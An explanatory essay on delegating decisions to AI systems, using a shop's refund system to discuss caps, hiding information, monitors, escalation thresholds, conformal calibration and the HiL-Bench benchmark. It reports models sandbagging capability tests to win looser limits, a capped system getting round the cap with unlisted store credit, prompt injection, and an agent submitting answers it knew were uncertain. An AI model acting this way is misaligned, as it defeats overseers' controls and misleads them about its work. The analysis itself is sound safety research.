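The table compares four arrangements for a bias of $20. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss.

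| Who decides | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The system, with full information and a cap of $80 | 0.0293 | $17 |
| The system, with full information and no cap | 0.0400 | $20 |
| The shop, without information | 0.0833 | $29 |
| The system, with no information and no cap | 0.1233 | $35 |

Without information, the shop would refund $50 on every claim and lose 1/12, or 0.0833, because the right amount varies. Even an uncapped system does better if its bias is below about $29, since its loss, $b^2$, is then below 1/12. As the bias approaches $50, the best cap falls towards $50. When the bias reaches $50, the system hits the cap on every claim, so the shop gains nothing from the system's information.

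### What hiding information does

In the worst arrangement in the table, the system is biased and has as little information about the claim as the shop does. It estimates that every claim deserves $50 and its bias adds $20, so it pays $70 every time.

The same thing happens when the shop hides only part of the record. Suppose the system reads some information $s$ and estimates that the claim deserves $m$. It then refunds $m + b$. Its estimate is right on average, so the expected loss splits into two parts:

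$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m+b-\theta)^2\big]=b^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid s)\big]$$

The second part is the uncertainty that remains after reading. Hiding information can only increase this uncertainty, and it doesn't change $b^2$. If the shop tells the system only whether a claim deserves more or less than $50, the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.0608. So hiding information doesn't help when the bias is constant. This matches Good's theorem, although that theorem concerns people who decide for themselves.

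A cap doesn't change the conclusion. Apart from a constant, the shop's expected loss for a given estimate $m$ is

$$g(m)=\begin{cases} b^2-m^2 & \text{if } m\le c-b\\ c^2-2cm & \text{if } m>c-b\end{cases}$$

This curve is concave, which means the average of two points on it never lies above the curve. More information spreads the estimates out, so it can only lower the average loss. The shop should therefore set a cap and let the system read everything.

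The shop can reduce its loss further by restricting both the refunds the system can pay and the information it receives. For example, it could permit refunds of only $25 or $75 and tell the system only whether the right amount is above or below $50. For a claim in the lower half, the system's estimate of the right amount is $25, but its bias raises its preferred payment to $45. It pays $25, which is closer to $45 than $75 is. For a claim in the upper half, its preferred payment is $95, so it pays $75. The shop would have made the same choices with the same information, so the bias no longer adds to its loss. The loss is 1/48, or 0.0208, compared with 0.0293 under the best cap.

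This arrangement depends on the shop knowing exactly how biased the system is and what it can infer. If the system works out what each claim deserves, perhaps from a record the shop forgot to hide, it pays $75 on every claim that deserves more than $30. The loss is then 0.0408, slightly worse than with no restriction. If the system's bias is $26 instead of $20, it pays $75 on every claim, and the loss is 0.1458. With that bias, the loss for a system with full information and a cap of $80 would be only 0.0450. A shop that is unsure of the bias or of what the system can infer has good reason to prefer the cap.

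The formula also gives a condition for hiding information from an uncapped system whose bias depends on what it reads. If customers' pleading messages raise the bias from $20 to $30, the first part of the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.09. Showing the messages then reduces the total loss only if they cut the remaining uncertainty by more than 0.05, out of an initial total of only 0.0833. Prompt injection is an extreme case of text that changes the system's bias.

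### When only restricted information works

If the shop has other aims, it may need to hide information even from a system that has no bias towards overpaying. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) gives an example in which the agent's goal is to match its action to the state. The principal wants the action to be 1/6 when the state is below 1/3, and 2/3 when it is above.

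Suppose the damage to a delivery is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $120. The system's objective is to refund the exact amount. The shop prefers two standard payments, $20 for damage below $40 and $80 for damage of $40 or more.

The shop can get exactly this result by restricting information. It tells the system only whether the damage is above or below $40. Damage averages $20 in the lower group and $80 in the upper group, so the system pays those amounts without being required to.

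If the system instead sees the exact damage, and the shop permits only refunds of $20 and $80, the system picks the nearer one, so it switches at the midpoint, $50. A customer with damage of $45 gets $20, although the shop wanted to pay him $80. On the original scale, the switch comes at 5/12 instead of 1/3, so the system pays the wrong amount on one claim in twelve. The shop could move the switch back to $40 by cutting the small payment from $20 to $0, but then every customer with minor damage would get the wrong amount.

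The example also works in reverse. If the shop wanted the switch at $50, it could permit only $20 and $80. Telling the system whether the damage is above or below $50 would not put the switch there, because the average damage is $25 in the lower group and $85 in the upper group.

This is consistent with the paper's best-known theorem, that restricting actions and restricting information are equivalent, because the theorem compares problems with different payoffs. Any problem about permitted actions has a matching problem about information. The principal chooses a set in each, which lists the permitted actions in the first and the boundaries between groups of states in the second. Any given set serves her equally well in both problems, apart from a change of scale. The theorem requires that the agent always gains more from raising the action when the state is higher, and less when the action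 is already high. It also assumes that the principal groups only neighbouring states and always permits the lowest and highest actions.

To build the matching problem, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk exchange the roles of the state and the action. Let $U_D(\theta,x)$ be the agent's payoff from action $x$ in state θ when the principal restricts actions. In the matching problem, $x$ is the state and θ is the action, and the agent's payoff $U_P$ satisfies

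$$\frac{\partial U_D(\theta,x)}{\partial x}=-\frac{\partial U_P(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}$$

The principal's payoffs satisfy the same equation. Applying this to the standard refund case reverses the bias, so the matching system favors refunds that are $20 too low. It may refund at most $100, and claims can deserve any amount up to $160.

Here the shop should tell the system the amount a customer deserves if it is below $80, and otherwise only that it is more than $80. Customers who deserve more than $80 deserve $120 on average, so the system pays each of them $100. A customer who deserves $90 gets $100, whereas a fully informed system would have paid him $70. Hiding the larger amounts serves the same purpose for this shop as the $80 cap did for the other one.

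The theorem lets economists solve one kind of problem with methods from the other. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use it to show that a regulator should put a simple cap on a monopoly's price when demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak. The cap should be higher if the firm can leave the market. The theorem doesn't imply that hiding records would work as well as capping payments in a particular shop's refund system.

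### When the shop doesn't know the bias

The best cap depends on the bias, which a shop may not know. Bergemann and colleagues show that, if the average bias is $\bar b$ and its variance is $\sigma^2$, the best cap is

$$c=1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}$$

as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap itself. If the bias is equally likely to be $10 or $30, the cap is about $78 and the loss is 0.0332. Without a cap it would be 0.05. The shop would like to allow $90 if the bias is $10 and only $70 if it is $30. Asking the system won't help, since a system with the larger bias would claim to have the smaller one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permissions does better than this single cap.

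Learning the bias in some other way would reduce the loss only from 0.0332 to 0.0313 in this example. Uncertainty about the bias can even lower the loss. With a known bias of $40, the best cap leaves a loss of 0.0747. If the bias is equally likely to be $30 or $50, the loss is 0.0726, because the cap limits the damage when the bias is $50 and the system does better work when it is $30. A designer who can set a cap may therefore accept a training method that lowers the average bias but makes it less predictable.

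### When tests should set the cap

AI companies commonly test a model's abilities before deciding how to release it. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such a test should affect the cap if the model may deliberately do badly, which is called *sandbagging*. They cite experiments in which models did worse on a test after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They assume that a system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more.

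Suppose a supplier delivers one of two systems, with equal probability. The weak system can process refunds of up to $85 and the strong one can process refunds of up to $100. If more capable systems are less biased, the weak one might have a bias of $30 and the strong one a bias of $10. The shop then wants a cap of $70 for the weak system and $90 for the strong one. The strong system benefits from showing its full ability in the test because this gets it the higher cap, and the weak system can't match its score. The shop therefore does as well as it would if it knew both the ability and the bias.

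Now suppose the strong system has the bias of $30 and the weak one the bias of $10. The shop would like to cap the strong system at $70 and the weak one at $85. But the strong system can fail the test on purpose to get the higher limit, so a rule that gives more freedom for a lower score doesn't work. Evaluation is then futile, in the paper's terms, and the shop can do no better than a single cap of about $78.

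If bias first rises with ability and then falls, testing ability still has some use. The best rule sets the same cap for all moderately capable systems and a looser one for very capable systems that have proved their ability.

The result depends on whether the system is willing to manipulate its score. If it simply does its best, a test can justify a tighter limit as easily as a looser one. Bergemann and colleagues also mention attempts to uncover hidden abilities by adding a little noise to a model, which would make sandbagging harder. Companies also have reason to restrict stronger models because these may do more damage if something goes wrong. The squared loss doesn't account for this, since it treats an error of $20 as equally bad whichever system makes it.

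### Planning for the worst claim

So far the shop has known how often each kind of claim occurs, but a shop entering a new market wouldn't. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss on the worst possible claim.

If the shop must choose one fixed set of permitted refunds and the bias is at most $50, no set does better on this measure than complete freedom. A rule that lets refunds vary usually permits, for some claim, the exact amount the system would pay if unrestricted, and on that claim the system overpays by its full bias. Rules that never permit such an amount do even worse. With a bias of $20, the worst loss is therefore at least 0.04.

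The $80 cap also meets this standard. The system overpays small claims by $20 and underpays a $100 claim by $20, so the loss never exceeds 0.04. A shop that adopts this cap improves its average without making its worst case worse. With a $70 cap, a $100 claim would produce a loss of 0.09.

A shop can lower its worst expected loss by choosing the limits at random. If the system has a bias of $50, the best fixed rule has a worst loss of 0.25. Suppose the shop instead permits only a $25 refund with probability 1/3, and any refund from $50 to $100 otherwise. The $25 refund suits claims that deserve little, and the range suits large ones. The worst expected loss falls to 0.1875.

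The best random rule always permits one low default refund, forbids the amounts just above it, and sometimes also permits a range of higher amounts whose endpoints vary. For a bias of $50, it lowers the worst loss to about 0.166. For a bias of $20, the default is $19.82 and the forbidden gap is 37 cents, but the worst loss falls only from 0.04 to 0.0393, so few shops would find it worth randomizing.

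He and colleagues show that the same rule can work as a procedure in which the system either keeps the default or asks for more freedom, and a lottery determines whether the request is granted. This resembles escalation, except that nobody looks at the claim. They also prove that the shop needs to know only an upper limit on the bias, because a rule designed for the largest possible bias remains the best one when the actual bias is unknown. This requires less knowledge than the formula for the single cap, which uses the average and variance, but the resulting rule protects against bad cases by doing less well in ordinary ones.

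### A weaker model that grants permissions

A small model could also set the limits for a more capable one. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that can detect the more capable model's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but cannot work out the right action. The monitor may also be biased.

Suppose the monitor wants refunds to be $10 higher than the shop does. The shop can let the monitor do one of three things: approve the system or impose a standard refund of $50, choose which refunds to permit, or set the system's rewards. The table gives the shop's expected loss in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas.

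| What the monitor controls | The system has no bias | The system has a bias of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or a standard refund | 0 | 0.0900 |
| The set of permitted refunds | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| The system's rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

When the system has no bias, the monitor would do best to leave it alone. But if the monitor can choose the permitted refunds, it imposes a minimum of $20, because by its standard the system pays too little. When the system has a bias of $30, the monitor caps refunds at $90, while the shop would have chosen a cap of $70. A monitor that controls the rewards can correct the system completely, but it corrects the system toward its own standard, so every refund is $10 too high.

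How much power the monitor should have depends on how likely the system is to be biased. If the probability of the $30 bias is below about 9%, the shop should let the monitor only approve or reject. If the probability is between about 9% and 12%, the shop should let the monitor choose which refunds are permitted, and if it is higher, the shop should let the monitor set the rewards. A monitor with a larger bias should have less power.

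Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward rules that gives the shop exactly the refunds it wants, even if the shop knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the system's bias, and the report determines the reward. The rules include extreme actions that the system takes only if the report is wrong. If the monitor's bias is at most $10, these could be refunding $160 on a claim for at most $100 and charging the customer $60. The monitor dislikes these results enough to report truthfully.

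In the model, nobody takes the extreme actions except in borderline cases with zero probability. In a real shop, someone would have to permit a $160 refund and trust that the monitor has measured the bias correctly. A cap is meant to make that trust unnecessary. The measurement could also fail if the system's reasoning no longer reflects what it is going to do, and OpenAI has already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way.

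### A system that has to look for itself

In all these models the agent gets its information without effort. A refund system with access to every record may still not read them, for instance because its developers trained it to answer quickly. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that decides how much to find out and has to make all the effort itself. The principal benefits from a better decision but makes none of the effort, so the agent usually investigates less than she would like.

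Restricting the system's actions is one possible remedy. Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that a principal can gain by forbidding a safe compromise. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be honest or false. The correct decision, which is to pay an honest claim or refuse a false one, is worth 1 to both the shop and the system. The wrong decision is worth 0, and paying half is worth 0.7 whether the claim is honest or false. If investigating reduces the system's payoff by 0.35 but not the shop's, the system expects only 0.65 from investigating, so it pays half without doing so. If the shop forbids paying half, the system can guess, for an expected payoff of 0.5, or investigate, for 0.65. It therefore investigates, and the value to the shop rises from 0.7 to 1.

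Ilinov and colleagues find no such benefit in their setting. Each action is right in exactly one state and worthless in the others, so there is no compromise action to forbid. The safest action is the one most likely to be right. If the shop forbade it, the system would investigate more, but it could not make the right decision in the most common case. Proposition 8 of their paper is that permitting every action is always among the best choices when the principal and the agent share the same goals and initial beliefs.

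The shop would do better to choose a system that is less sure of the answer in advance. If the principal gives one of two states a probability $p$, her best agent gives it a probability of

$$\frac{\sqrt p}{\sqrt p+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

A shop that thinks 70% of claims are honest should want a system that starts by assuming about 60% are. Such a system investigates more, which helps the shop more than the slight difference in belief hurts it. A system that started from 50% would investigate even more, but it would give too little weight to judging honest claims correctly.

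The result concerns one reason to restrict actions, which is to make an agent work harder. It doesn't affect the case for the $80 cap, which protects the shop from a system with a different goal. It also shows a limit of open perception, because permission to read a record is of little use if the system has no reason to read it.

### Actions that nobody listed

Economists usually take an agent's goals as given, but *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that the designers of an AI system try to choose them. In the standard case, reducing the agent's bias can lower the loss more than the cap does. When the bias is $20, the best cap lowers the loss from 0.04 to 0.0293. Halving the bias and adjusting the cap would lower it to 0.0087. Nobody can yet set a model's goals that precisely, and the developers who could reduce the bias usually work for a company other than the shop.

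The model also assumes that the system can determine the correct refund for every claim. A language model sometimes misreads a record or invents one. These errors add to the loss, and a cap prevents only those that would lead to very large payments. A constant bias may also be a poor description of the system's behavior. A system that overpays by $20 on average might refund the right amount on most claims and $100 too much on a few, which would make squared losses much higher and a cap more valuable.

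Bergemann and colleagues allow the principal to be unsure which actions a system can take, but assume she knows the full list of possible actions. For an AI system, this is the assumption that matters most. A shop can't draw up such a list for a system that writes its own messages and code. It might, for example, offer store credit on top of a refund.

The $80 cap gives the system a reason to do this on exactly the claims where the cap takes effect. For a claim that deserves $100, the system would pay $120 without the cap. If it can add $40 in store credit to the $80 refund, the customer still gets $120. If it does the same on every capped claim, the shop's loss goes back to 0.04, the same as without the cap. An unlisted action could also be much worse than anything on the list, and then the squared distance between two refunds would not measure the harm.

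Even a complete list of single actions would leave out combinations, such as several refunds that each stay under the cap. Bergemann and colleagues note that the model could treat a sequence of steps as one action. That would be correct in theory, but the list would become too long for anyone to decide which sequences to permit. They suggest using earlier economic research on contracts that still work when the principal doesn't know all of the agent's options, but they leave the problem open for AI.

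The argument for letting the system read everything is also weaker when nobody can list every action the system could take. The calculation behind that argument assumes that information only helps the system decide what a claim deserves, but a password or a description of a software fault gives it new actions. A shop can remove credentials and technical notes from what the system reads while leaving customers' orders and past claims. Sorting records this way is easier than listing every action, though someone still has to recognize which facts a capable system could use.

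## Detecting when a case falls outside the remit

Unlike a cap on refunds, escalation works only if the system detects something odd about a claim. If the shop's check had missed the three earlier empty-box claims, the system would have refunded the headphones, and nobody would have known there was a decision to make.

### Where to put the tripwire

A tripwire can examine the incoming case, the action the system proposes, or the system's own uncertainty.

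An input check examines a claim before the refund system acts on it. A small separate program can do this, for instance by counting how often a customer has reported an empty box, and it still works when the refund system makes poor decisions. But because the check runs before the system responds, it may hold up a strange message that would have led only to a polite reply.

A check on the proposed action examines the tool call. In the shop, the payment software performs this check by comparing the refund amount with the $100 limit. Liang and colleagues' A2H protocol also runs the check outside the model, using a manifest that lists the actions that need approval. The check is reliable when the action itself shows the problem, but a refund of $85 looks the same whether or not the box was empty.

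An uncertainty check compares the system's estimate of its chance of being right with a threshold. Separate software can make the comparison, but the system supplies the estimate. The check is still useful because the system may be the only one that has read the whole file. A limit on the number of steps, which A2H also has, catches some of the same problems without relying on the system's estimate, since any program can count steps.

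### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how sure a pattern-recognition machine should be before it acts alone. Such machines, including those that read printed characters, could decline to classify an unclear input.

Suppose a right decision costs nothing, an error costs 1, escalation costs $c$, and the person always decides correctly. If the system's best option has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of $1-p$, and escalating costs $c$. The system should therefore act when

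$$1-p\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-c$$

In the shop, paying a false claim for headphones costs $85 and an employee's check costs $6. Dividing both by 85 makes the cost of an error 1 and $c$ about 0.07, so the system should pay only if it estimates at least a 93% chance that the claim is honest. For the $38 kettle, $c$ is about 0.16, so the threshold is 84%. The fixed 90% threshold in the shop's original rule is right only for claims of $60, so it sends staff too many smaller claims and too few larger ones.

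If the employee gets a share $e$ of cases wrong, the expected loss from escalating rises to $c+e$ and the confidence threshold falls to $1-c-e$. With an employee error rate of 3%, the system should handle headphones claims alone when its confidence is at least about 90%.

### Cases handled and errors made

A lower threshold lets the system handle more claims, but it also leads to more errors. Suppose the system's confidence is 99% for 700 of 1,000 headphones claims, 95% for 200, 80% for 80 and 55% for the last 20. The table shows the results if these figures match its actual accuracy and it escalates the claims with the lowest confidence. For simplicity, every error costs $85.

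| Claims the system escalates | Number escalated | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 | $3,570 |
| Those at 55% | 20 | 33 | $2,925 |
| Those at 80% or less | 100 | 17 | $2,045 |
| Those at 95% or less | 300 | 7 | $2,395 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 |

The first 20 checks prevent nine errors, almost one for every two checks. The next 80 prevent one error for every five checks, and the 200 after that prevent one for every twenty. At $6 a check, preventing each of those last errors costs the shop $120, more than the $85 it saves. The shop should stop before those last 200 checks, as the 93% threshold implies.

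Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the escalation rate. Let $R(s)$ be the share of claims on which the system's chance of error is greater than $s$. If it escalates every claim with a chance of error above $t$, its error rate on all claims is

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s)$$

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 1.7%. The shop could predict those 17 errors by counting how many claims fall at each confidence level, without finding out which decisions were wrong.

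The prediction fails if the confidence figures are wrong. Suppose the system assigns 95% confidence to 200 claims but gets only 80% of them right. It still handles them alone, because 95% is above the threshold, and makes 40 errors instead of 10. Language models can be overconfident in this way, so a shop that uses Chow's rule must first correct the model's figures or find a method that doesn't need accurate ones.

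### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, a method of this kind, uses a sample of cases with known answers to decide how much confidence is enough. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. If their system, KnowNo, is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one, because metal may damage the microwave.

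KnowNo has the model write four possible next steps, and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. To calibrate the system, people mark the right option in $N$ sample cases. For each case, the researchers calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, which is large when the model did badly. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position

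$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate they are willing to accept. Call this number $\hat q$. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option with a score of at least $1-\hat q$. If it keeps exactly one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 sample cases and an accepted failure rate of 15%, $k$ is 341. If the 341st number is 0.7, KnowNo keeps options with scores of 0.3 or more. The robot then asks for help if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, but picks up the plastic bowl if they score 0.85 and 0.1.

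KnowNo is guaranteed to keep the right option in at least 85% of new cases. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 samples, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

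This 85% is an average over possible sets of samples, and an unlucky set gives less. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a higher level, so that the set they have meets the target with 99% probability. With 400 samples, this means aiming for about 89% to get at least 85%.

Errors accumulate over a task with several steps. If they are independent, five steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only 77% of the time. The robot's earlier actions also affect which cases it meets later. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by its weakest step, which restores the guarantee for the complete task.

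In one experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. KnowNo needed help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method that adds up the model's raw confidence scores needed help at 72% to choose plans equally well. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help by 10–24%. The robot still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, so it could rarely work without a person nearby.

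In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, and that the person answers correctly.

The guarantee also puts only a loose limit on failures among the cases the robot handles alone. If it asks for help in two-thirds of cases and fails in 15% overall, all the failures could fall in the remaining third, making the failure rate there 45%. A shop that wanted at most 15% errors among the claims its system settles would need a different calculation. The average doesn't protect every group of customers either, since the system could handle kettle claims very well and headphone claims badly.

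### When the cases change

The guarantee's largest weakness is its assumption that new cases come from the same source as the samples. Suppose the shop calibrates its system in October, and in December a fifth of the claims involve a new fraud with forged photographs. If the system always drops the right answer on those claims and does as well as before on the rest, it keeps the right answer in 68% of cases instead of 85%. The procedure does not detect the change. The threshold stays the same, and the number of escalations may fall if the forgeries are convincing.

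Calibration works best for kinds of ambiguity the shop has already seen, such as a customer who bought two kettles and doesn't say which one broke. It is less reliable for detecting cases outside the remit, because those cases often differ from the samples used for calibration.

There are partial remedies. If the shop knows how the mix of claims has changed, it can give more weight to the samples that resemble the new mix. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to adjust the accepted failure rate after every case:

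$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the system dropped the right answer in case $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each failure makes the system more cautious. Its long-run failure rate approaches the target no matter how the cases change, but it can fail many times in a row before it adapts. The shop also has to learn the right answer for every claim, including those nobody reviewed, which is a problem for any system that learns from the answers it receives.

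### When harm is rare

Even an accurate tripwire produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare enough. Suppose a company's systems take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its tripwire detects 90% of harmful actions and has a *false alarm rate* of 1%, meaning that it goes off for 1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the 10 harmful actions, and it also stops about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

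$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

Under Chow's rule, having a person check these alarms at $6 each is still worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than about $6,700. Checking therefore makes sense for a system that can delete a hospital's records, but not for one that can refund at most $100. The number of alarms affects how carefully people read them, which the calculation leaves out.

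The company could run a second check on the actions that set off the first. If the second check is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 108 alarms remain, of which eight are real. But the two checks together miss about two harmful actions a day instead of one. If both checks use similar models, their errors overlap and the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

The false alarm rate is also much easier to measure than the detection rate, because the company has a million harmless actions a day to test on but few harmful ones. If the tripwire catches nine of ten known harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The known cases may also be the easiest to detect, since somebody has already discovered them.

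### When unfamiliar cases can be recognized at all

A shop can train a detector on plenty of ordinary claims, but it has no examples of frauds that nobody has invented yet. Researchers call the task of recognizing such inputs *out-of-distribution detection*. Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when more training data would be enough to solve it, and extended their results in a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

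The detector trains only on familiar cases and then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. The problem is learnable if some training method gets as close as we like to the best available detector, given enough familiar examples, for every mixture that might occur. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of a detector $h$ on familiar cases, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ the share of unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

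$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that any available detector can reach. In words, a single detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of case as two detectors that each specialize in one.

Suppose a new fraud produces claims that look exactly like honest ones. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on honest claims, and one that flags everything makes none on false claims, so the right side of the equation is zero. But a single detector must treat identical claims the same way. If a tenth of the claims are false, the best it can do is accept every claim and be wrong 10% of the time, so the condition fails. More honest examples won't help, because the shop would see the same examples whether false claims made up 1% of the total or 90%.

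It follows that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases of every possible kind. Learning can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar cases never look the same. Fang and colleagues show this for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Limited complexity normally makes learning from examples possible, but here the training data don't show how to treat cases that fall between the familiar ones. If the detector accepts those cases, it may let in something new, but rejecting them will flag ordinary claims it happens not to have seen.

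Detection can be learned for some narrower problems. If only a limited number of familiar distributions can occur, learning is possible exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can come close to the best result both on familiar cases and on all the unfamiliar ones that might accompany them. The theory therefore supports detection when new cases look clearly different, as when a customer asks the refund system for legal advice. It gives little reason to expect that a detector would catch a fraudster who has studied honest claims. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, which favours a narrow remit with its own detector.

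Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detectors work reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that the same number of examples must be enough for every problem in the allowed range, several of the negative results become positive. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because a shop might know that enough examples would solve its problem without knowing how many it needs.

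### Filters weaker than the system they check

Designers usually make the separate check smaller and faster than the main system, since a check of the same size would double the cost. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell prompts that lead to harmful answers from ordinary ones. The proof applies to filters that can't look inside the model, even if their designers try out as many prompts on the model as is practical while training the filter.

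Filtering the answers can be just as hard, even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. This result concerns cases where harm is difficult to judge from the answer, since a filter would be easy to build if the harm were easy to recognize. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

The theorems show that such models exist, but not that any current model is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That is right if "safe" means guaranteed safe for every possible model and prompt, but a filter that stops most bad prompts in practice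 is still useful.

The results also raise a problem for using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Bengio's team says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that a company might be able to afford a very capable checker for a few risky actions but not for all its work. The shop's $100 limit avoids this problem because it only checks a number in a payment request.

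### Whether agents ask: HiL-Bench

Many developers give an agent a tool for asking questions and let the agent decide when to use it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tests how well this works. Scale AI sells training data and tests to AI developers.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers took tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, for a total of 1,131 "blockers". In 42% of these, information is missing, as when a query has to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictory. An agent can't guess the answers or find them by searching, and it has to resolve every blocker to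 solve the task.

Agents discover most blockers only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the database tasks without access to the databases and background documents, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This supports open perception, since an agent that can't examine its environment doesn't discover what it is missing.

Another language model plays the human. It supplies the missing information if a question concerns a specific blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of questions that concern a blocker, with *recall*, the share of blockers the agent asks about:

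$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table gives the results for four models. A model counts as solving a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Ask-F1 |
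|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
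| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

On the software tasks, every model failed to ask about more than 60% of the blockers. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the researchers had told the agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they couldn't find something out for themselves.

The drop in the share of tasks solved exaggerates how often agents fail to ask, partly because one missed blocker ruins an attempt. An agent that asks about each blocker independently, with a probability of about 61%, would resolve all four in a typical database task only 14% of the time. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once in about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39%.

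The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked few questions and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of one class of Claude's failures when it had no way to ask and 40% when it could, though each figure comes from just 20 cases. Software that read the reasoning and stopped the submission might prevent these failures. Better detection of uncertainty wouldn't, because Claude had already detected it.

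Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks and asked about 53% of the blockers, with an Ask-F1 of 53%. The paper's results don't extend to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

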